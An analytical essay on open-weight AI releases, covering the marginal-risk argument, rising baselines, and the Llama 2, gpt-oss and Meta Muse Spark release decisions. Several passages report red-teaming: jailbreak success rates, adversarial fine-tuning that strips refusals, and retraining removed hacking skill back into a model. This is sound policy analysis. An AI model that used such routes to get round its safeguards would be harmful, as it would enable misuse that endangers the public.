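Developers compare each new release with the public baseline, the best model anyone can already download. This baseline can rise but hardly ever fall, so each release permanently changes the comparison for the next one.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a model that scores 60 or higher gives novices serious help in making a known pathogen. The best open model scores 50, and five developers in turn each publish a model 2 points better than the last.

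| Release | Score | Gain over the previous best open model | Gain over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 58 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 60 | 2 | 10 |

If every developer follows a rule against adding more than 3 points, all five releases pass and the fifth reaches the danger line. If the third developer found a problem and could recall its model before the fourth release, the best remaining open model would score 54, so the fourth would add 4 points and fail. Without recall, the fourth is still compared with the third model and passes, even though releasing the third was a mistake.

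Such steps would be even harder to notice in real tests. Wallace and colleagues reported margins of error several percentage points wide for some of their gpt-oss results, so a 2-point gain could easily look like no gain. They warned that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical capability this way "without any clear step change improvements".

The baseline also rose while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss, because two Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. On a marginal test, this must have strengthened the case for release, since the same gpt-oss weights now added less risk even though they were no safer in themselves. Wallace and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion in writing.

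OpenAI's High threshold would stop the fifth release in the illustration if OpenAI had set it correctly. But the other developers need a similar limit. If one of them considers only how much its model adds to those already available and releases the 60-point model, the next developer can argue that its own 60-point model adds nothing.

Developers could avoid the problem by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, as in the table's last column. Kapoor and colleagues' method comes close to this. Its second and third steps describe the world without open models, so earlier open releases don't count as part of the baseline. In an earlier policy brief, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), some of the same researchers likewise chose closed models and existing technologies as the baseline. OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a different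 test, though Kapoor and colleagues did allow for other baselines.

A baseline that excludes open models can still rise, because closed models keep improving. Meta's 2026 criterion for "net new" harm is stricter because it compares having the model with having no general-purpose AI at all.

The danger line can also move. If hospitals patch their software and DNA companies screen their orders while models improve, it might take a score of 65 to do the damage that 60 did before. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step accounts for this, and it is the best reply to the table. As long as somebody keeps track of the total, this also gives small steps an advantage over large ones, because defenders have more time and a government has several chances to notice that the total is approaching 60.

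### Equivalent on which test?

Models with similar overall scores can differ widely in particular skills. Amazon (2026) published a comparison of open and closed models when it released its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on 1 December. The table below shows four of the comparison's twelve benchmarks, including Ultra Long Horizon, which Amazon wrote. Claude Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's leading public model, and the other four models have open weights.

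| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 72.6 |

All five models look about equal on the first row. On the last two, the open models are far behind Fable 5.2 and differ widely from one another. So a developer who wanted to show that its release added nothing new could probably find a benchmark to support that claim.

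Ergo is a good test of the marginal-risk argument because a stronger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was already public when Ergo came out. Withholding Ergo would have kept little from most attackers. But releasing it may still have added some risk, because it beat Kimi on Ultra Long Horizon, and gpt-oss lacked the ability to stay on course through a long task when OpenAI tried to make it good at hacking.

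General scores can also make open models look closer to closed ones in a dangerous skill than they are. On a general index, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only about three months behind the best closed models when its weights came out. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability. Their tests included ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known software flaw and must build a complete working attack on it (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

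Practical differences also matter, especially to attackers with little money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while Muse Spark Open has 816 billion and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta promoted its model as one people could run on Apple desktop computers. It was also released with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Although Meta's model adds very little to what was already public on test scores, a small group that wants to retrain a model on its own machines might still prefer it.

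Ergo may be less convenient to run for now. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimised the model for its own chips, which left some doubt about how easily others could run it at first. But such inconvenience tends not to last once people can modify a model freely.

Licences and trust matter mostly to people who obey the rules. An American hospital may refuse to use a Chinese model, or lack permission to use one commercially, while a criminal will ignore the licence. An American model with a permissive licence can therefore be valuable to the hospital even when it gives the criminal nothing new, which is a point in favour of release. Release also carries an indirect risk, because businesses and researchers who adopt a trusted model improve it, and some publish the results. A popular model could therefore become more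 dangerous than an equally capable one that few people develop further.

### The open models of late 2026

Open models now trail closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a general index by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, against 368 for Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

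The delay has varied without a steady trend. Raschka put it at 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1 model when it came out in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead measured the delay by the length of task a model can handle, and found it was about 4.4 months. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

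These figures matter to the marginal-risk argument because they suggest that keeping one frontier model closed delays public access to its general abilities by months, not years. Since an open model may match today's closed models within months, governments could start the kind of monitoring NTIA recommended with closed models and draw conclusions before open weights with similar abilities are released.

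OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated Astra, a closed model, as Critical for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI had not given any model that rating before. It judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Meta's case is less clear-cut. It rated the original, closed Muse Spark as High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and six months later it published the weights of version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. Version 1.2 may not warrant the same rating. If it would also be High without safeguards, the risk of releasing it depends largely on which safeguards still work when someone else runs and retrains the model.

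Other open models have probably reached the level of biology capability that OpenAI called High in 2025, whether or not their developers use that label. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve benchmarks, and SecureBio had found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its biology knowledge tests. This evidence is indirect, because none of the twelve benchmarks is specifically about pathogens, and Kimi K3's weak hacking results show that a model with strong general ability can still be weak in a particular area. But OpenAI was already treating a closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, and open models have improved greatly since then.

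Moonshot addressed hacking when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skill, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", but argued that open models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) found it unusual for a launch post to explain so frankly how a company had measured and reduced a model's ability to write working attacks.

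Moonshot weakened a skill in Kimi K3 that was already well below the closed frontier, which is more than a purely marginal argument would require. Its stated aim uses the word "absolute" but still sets a marginal standard. If the frontier includes closed models, an open model could come just short of Astra without extending the frontier. That would make something close to a Critical capability permanently available to the public, while the closed models it was compared with remain subject to filters, bans and withdrawal.

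The reduction may also be reversible. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its product site, Kimi, as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Outsiders could try to train the missing skill back in, starting from a model that scored 65.7% in Moonshot's test of realistic command-line work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Would holding back slow anyone down?

Supporters of the marginal-risk argument can point to Meta's experience in 2026. While Meta kept Muse Spark closed, Moonshot published Kimi K3, and the best open models kept improving. When Meta's weights became available, other open models were well ahead on most of Amazon's tests. The six-month delay seems to have disadvantaged honest users somewhat while doing very little to hinder attackers.

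Critics can reply that this reasoning barely applies to a developer in the lead. Moonshot had no open equivalent of K3.1 Pro to cite, so restraint could have kept something from attackers. The reasoning also has a problem that affects all developers, because two that are each about to publish a 60-point model can both say that the other's release makes their own harmless. Each is right about its own decision, but the danger line is still crossed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method doesn't coordinate such decisions and that it omits both the benefits of release and unforeseen dangers.

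Governments could coordinate, but they have been cautious. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws. If China applied such rules to general-purpose weights, it could slow progress in the best openly available models more than any single American company could, because the leading open models are Chinese. Developers would then have a much weaker case for releasing a model on the grounds that someone else will publish a similar one, although weights already published would be unaffected.

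The two sides mostly agree that each new release adds a little risk. They disagree about whether holding back would delay the danger long enough to be useful, and Moonshot's decision makes it possible to test this. The British and American testers could repeat their hacking assessment on each leading open model, after fine-tuning it as an attacker would. If outsiders restore K3.1 Pro's missing skill within weeks, or another developer soon publishes an equally capable model that has it, Moonshot's restraint will have hardly delayed the danger and the marginal-risk argument will look right. If open models are still far behind in hacking a year from now, despite catching up in general coding, restraint by a leading developer will have given defenders a year to fix their software.

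## Releases that were delayed, withheld or reversed

Meta and OpenAI have both held back open-weight models, citing safety. The delays up to 2025 were short, though Meta never released one size of Llama 2. Mistral also kept some models closed, for commercial reasons. In 2026 Meta launched its Muse Spark models as closed products, then published the weights of one of them six months after the first launch.

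### The missing size of Llama 2

In July 2023, Meta released three of the four sizes of Llama 2 that Touvron and colleagues described. They wrote that the company was delaying the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to red-team the model sufficiently.

Poor quality was probably not why Meta held the model back. The paper includes its benchmark scores, which mostly fall between those of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Meta also had no obvious commercial reason to leave a mid-sized model out of a range it was giving away.

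But the same scores make it hard to believe that the model was especially dangerous. Meta published the 70-billion-parameter version that day, which would presumably be more useful to a fraudster. Meta seems to have been following a procedure that required red teaming for each size, and this one hadn't finished. It also held back the pretrained version, which is slightly odd because it had red-teamed only the chat models and released the other pretrained models anyway.

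Meta never released the general-purpose 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On 24 August 2023, however, it published Code Llama, a set of programming models made by training Llama 2 further on code, including one with 34 billion parameters. Anyone who wanted a chatbot of that size could train those weights further for ordinary conversation. It is unclear why Meta never released the original, but doing so may no longer have been worth the work once newer models existed.

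### The 25-day delay of gpt-oss

In early July 2025 OpenAI was about a week from launching its open model. On 11 July Altman postponed it, writing that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. According to Gizmodo (2025), he added that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" and that this was new for OpenAI. Aidan Clark, a research leader at the company, called the model phenomenal but said the bar for an open release was high. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes him as writing, "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI regularly deprecates its closed models, meaning that it retires them from service.

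None of the three companies has linked a delay to permanence more directly than OpenAI did here. OpenAI had already postponed the model once, in June, without citing safety. Altman said then that his researchers had made an unexpected advance and needed more time, and he put the release off until later in the summer.

Some people online also guessed that OpenAI delayed the July release because it was afraid of being outshone by Kimi K2, which Moonshot released on the same day as Altman's post. OpenAI didn't confirm this, and it doesn't fit very well with the launch 25 days later. The model OpenAI released was far smaller than Kimi K2, and 25 days is too short to train a much stronger one.

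The second explanation, a late technical fault, is harder to dismiss. Yuchen Jin, an AI developer, posted that he had heard OpenAI "realized a big issue just before release", but said he could not share the reason. He also said the model was much smaller than Kimi K2, which turned out to be true, so he may have had a real source. Gizmodo reported the rumour and thought any retraining could push the launch towards the autumn. If OpenAI did have to retrain part of the model, it would have needed to repeat some safety tests on the new version, so Altman's statement about safety testing would have been true but incomplete.

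OpenAI must have used at least part of the delay to compare the adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss with Kimi K2, because Wallace and colleagues report that comparison and Kimi K2's weights came out on the day of the postponement. The outside review may also have overlapped with the delay. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and 16 business days passed between Altman's post and the launch, but the two periods need not be the same.

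The delay also strengthened the case for release, because OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with the new Chinese models. There is no sign that OpenAI waited for this reason, and it could hardly have known how good those models would be. But when a developer delays an open release, competitors may release models in the meantime that make its own look less risky.

OpenAI probably delayed the release at least partly for the reason Altman gave. It completed an expensive study of the problem he and Clark had raised, and published it on launch day. But the tuned model stayed below the High threshold, so this case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld the model if it had reached that threshold.

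### Zuckerberg's warning in July 2025

On 30 July Zuckerberg suggested, much more vaguely, that Meta might hold models back too. In a letter on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that such technology would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. She also pointed out a commercial reason for doing so, since competitors can copy or adapt a model once its weights are public.

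Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* reproduces a fuller answer that Zuckerberg gave on Meta's earnings call the same day. He said his thinking had not particularly changed, since Meta had never open-sourced everything, and he expected it to keep releasing leading open models. He added that some models were becoming too big for most other people to use, and he wondered whether publishing those was "really just primarily helping competitors". He also saw "a whole different set of safety concerns" as companies approached real superintelligence.

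The order of his reasons is informative because Meta was already dealing with size and competition, while the safety concerns were about a technology that nobody had built yet. He may have been thinking of Llama 4 Behemoth, a model of nearly two trillion parameters that Meta had previewed in April but not released. If so, Meta had a practical reason to withhold a model before it had a safety reason.

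Neither of the practical reasons is easy to reconcile with Zuckerberg's earlier position. Engadget noted that his 2024 essay had played down the technical advantage Meta gave away by publishing any one model. Meta also published the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that year, when hardly anyone could run it at home. The size argument has some merit, because a model that only large companies can run does little for students or small firms. But it concerns how useful a release would be, and many more people will be able to run the same model in a few years, when its weights will still be available.

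Zuckerberg did not link either statement to a particular model, so the statements are better evidence that Meta's intentions had changed than that it had found a danger.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Eight months later Meta launched a leading model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026) presented it as the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division Zuckerberg had set up to build advanced AI. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that developers who had built projects on Llama were worried. It described the launch as mostly a business decision, since Meta was offering a private preview of an API and seemed to want the kind of business customers that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have.

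There was also a safety case for keeping this model closed, the strongest in the record of these companies. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report on launch day, although the published report is dated 28 April. In the report, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards and moderate or lower after them.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the evidence for the first rating. Muse Spark scored well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta then worked with Faculty, a British AI company, on 44 tasks meant to represent the steps where real attacks usually get stuck, such as synthesising a chemical agent or avoiding detection while planning. Specialists wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it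 averaged at least half the points and "likely enabling" at 70%.

Meta ran the same tasks on a version of Muse Spark without most of its safety training and on three open-weight models, which it did not name. The table shows the number of tasks on which Muse Spark and the two stronger open models reached at least the lower mark.

| Tasks | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B |
|---|---|---|---|
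| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |

Open model A, which Meta described as close to the best open-weight model of the time, did about as well as Muse Spark. Small differences mean little here, partly because Meta used model A to grade all the answers. So by the spring of 2026, anyone could download a model that gave roughly the same help on these tasks and use it without a developer monitoring them. A company that cared only about marginal risk could have used this result to argue for publishing Muse Spark. Meta still rated Muse Spark high, which suggests it was judging how dangerous the model was in itself.

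The tests probably understate what the model can do. Meta ran these tasks without web search or other tools, so it called the scores a lower bound. Meta also said it would wait to fully assess one scenario, the development of new biological weapons by a group with extensive resources, until a future deployment made it relevant.

### Safeguards that would not survive a download

Meta lowered the rating from high to moderate with several layers of protection. The model refuses dangerous questions, and the service discourages people who keep asking and monitors users' long-term behavior for worrying patterns. Meta did not publish the full list of safeguards, because describing them would weaken them.

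Only some of Meta's safeguards are in the model's weights. The refusal rates Meta reported are for the whole Meta AI app, including any protections outside the model. The app responded safely to 98% of the prompts in BioTIER, the set of biology questions that Meta uses in its framework, compared with 21% for Kimi K2.5, an open model. On a set of virology questions that specialists thought a model should refuse, the figures were 87% for Meta AI and zero for Kimi K2.5. These are good results for a closed product, but they do not show how the model would respond if someone ran it on their own computer without the app's protections.

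Other results in the report show why the outer layers mattered. In Meta's tests with an automated attacker that adapted over several turns, the model broke Meta's content policy in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. An outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks. Meta patched most of them in its app before launch and could keep patching afterwards. Before launch, Meta also tried early versions on a small share of its users, with the chemical and biological safeguards already switched on.

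Meta stated that its assessment did "not include malicious fine-tuning scenarios", because users would not have the weights. That was sensible for a closed launch, but it meant that in April Meta had no published basis for saying that an open Muse Spark would be safe. Meta's own framework would have required more tests and different safeguards before it released the weights.

The high rating may not be why Meta kept the model closed. Meta designed the tests around a launch in its own app, so it must have planned a closed release before it had the final results. The report explains why Muse Spark was safe enough for Meta AI, but not why Meta chose to launch it only there. The rating would have been a good reason to withhold the weights, but Meta had commercial reasons that would have led to the same decision.

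### The promised weights

Meta changed direction on 10 August 2026. It released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough for a laptop, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). By October it had released several versions in different ways:

| Date in 2026 | Model | How Meta released it |
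|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, in Meta's own products |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, with an API for outside developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision announced on the weights |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Open weights |

Muse Glimmer was already a partial opening of the closed models, because Meta trained it by distillation from Muse Spark. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's model card, lists refusal training among the safeguards and describes a model that can read screenshots and charts, work out why a tool failed, and try again. A model with 30 billion parameters can't absorb all of a large model's knowledge, but whatever it did absorb from a model that Meta had rated high is now permanently public. Meta therefore had to keep the dangerous parts of Muse Spark's knowledge out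 of the answers Muse Glimmer learned from, or rely on the smaller model being unable to learn them.

The larger model's weights took longer to release. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported in August that they would come "in coming weeks", and Meta released them 66 days later. Meta may have spent some of that time on safety. It said in its October announcement that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry "their own considerations". It had also prepared the model to run on several makes of chip and on a pair of Apple desktop computers, which takes time too. Meta did not explain the gap or describe it as a delay.

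### What supported the decision to publish

Meta stated that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its framework requires for release, and left the details to the model card and a later report. The announcement contains no rating for the model before safeguards and no mention of the capability training that Meta had promised in April for any open release. Meta may have done the training without mentioning it. By comparison, OpenAI published its adversarial fine-tuning study on the same day it released gpt-oss.

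Version 1.2 might have met the thresholds by being less dangerous than the April model even without safeguards, perhaps because Meta had removed hazardous biology from its training data. This would be more reassuring than if the model had relied on safeguards, but it is less likely. Meta would have had good reason to advertise such a change, and Muse Spark 1.1 had again needed safeguards to reach the moderate level, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

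Meta may instead have relied on the model's refusals, as its emphasis on extra safety training suggests. Refusals would meet the standard in Meta's framework if they survived further training by an attacker, but published research gives little reason to expect that they would.

Monitoring cannot have limited misuse of the open model as it did for the closed one. Seven companies offered hosted versions at launch, and each could add filters and ban users, but four sites offered the weights for download. The announcement does not make clear whether Meta's assessment counted the hosts' safeguards, which an attacker can avoid by running the model on two desktop computers.

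These questions have become more pressing since 2025 because Muse Spark Open, unlike gpt-oss, can read images. Patel's Petri dish example is therefore no longer hypothetical for an American open-weight model.

### Why Meta reversed course

Zuckerberg defended Meta's return to open weights in *The Future Is for Everyone*, an essay he published with Muse Glimmer, arguing that the biggest risk from AI is that a few companies or governments control it. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific dangers other people raise. He also wrote that Meta could resume open releases now that its Superintelligence Labs were operating, which suggests that the pause was partly organisational. These reasons had little to do with new safety evidence.

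Competition also explains a good deal. Nolan thought Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The market also had an opening for a strong Western open model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than the best Western one before that week in October, when Meta and Reflection, an American start-up, announced theirs. Meta also published its weights before Reflection and Mistral published those of the models they had just announced.

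European regulation was probably not a motive, since the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Zuckerberg also changed his mind about helping competitors, or at least about how much it mattered. In 2025 he worried that publishing large models would mainly benefit them. In his 2026 essay he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (reported in Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

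Zuckerberg offered two safeguards. Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each release met them, which would reduce his control over the decision. He also proposed giving the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and fix security flaws. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he presented this as a way to strengthen infrastructure without slowing releases.

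The second proposal resembles OpenAI's 2024 advice to prepare defenders before a wide release, but it would not delay the release to do so. Zuckerberg wrote that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. The proposal for the board is more promising, though Meta's October announcement did not mention any role for the board in approving Muse Spark Open.

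Muse Spark 1.3 may make Meta's reasons clearer. When Meta launched the model in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights, Constantin reported. If Meta releases them after its paying customers have moved to a newer model, it will appear to open models once it no longer needs to sell them. That policy could still be cautious if Meta uses the closed period to watch how people misuse a model before giving up the power to stop them. If Meta instead keeps version 1.3 closed after its successor arrives, and publishes tests showing that an attacker could retrain it past the threshold, outsiders will be able to check its reason for withholding the model.
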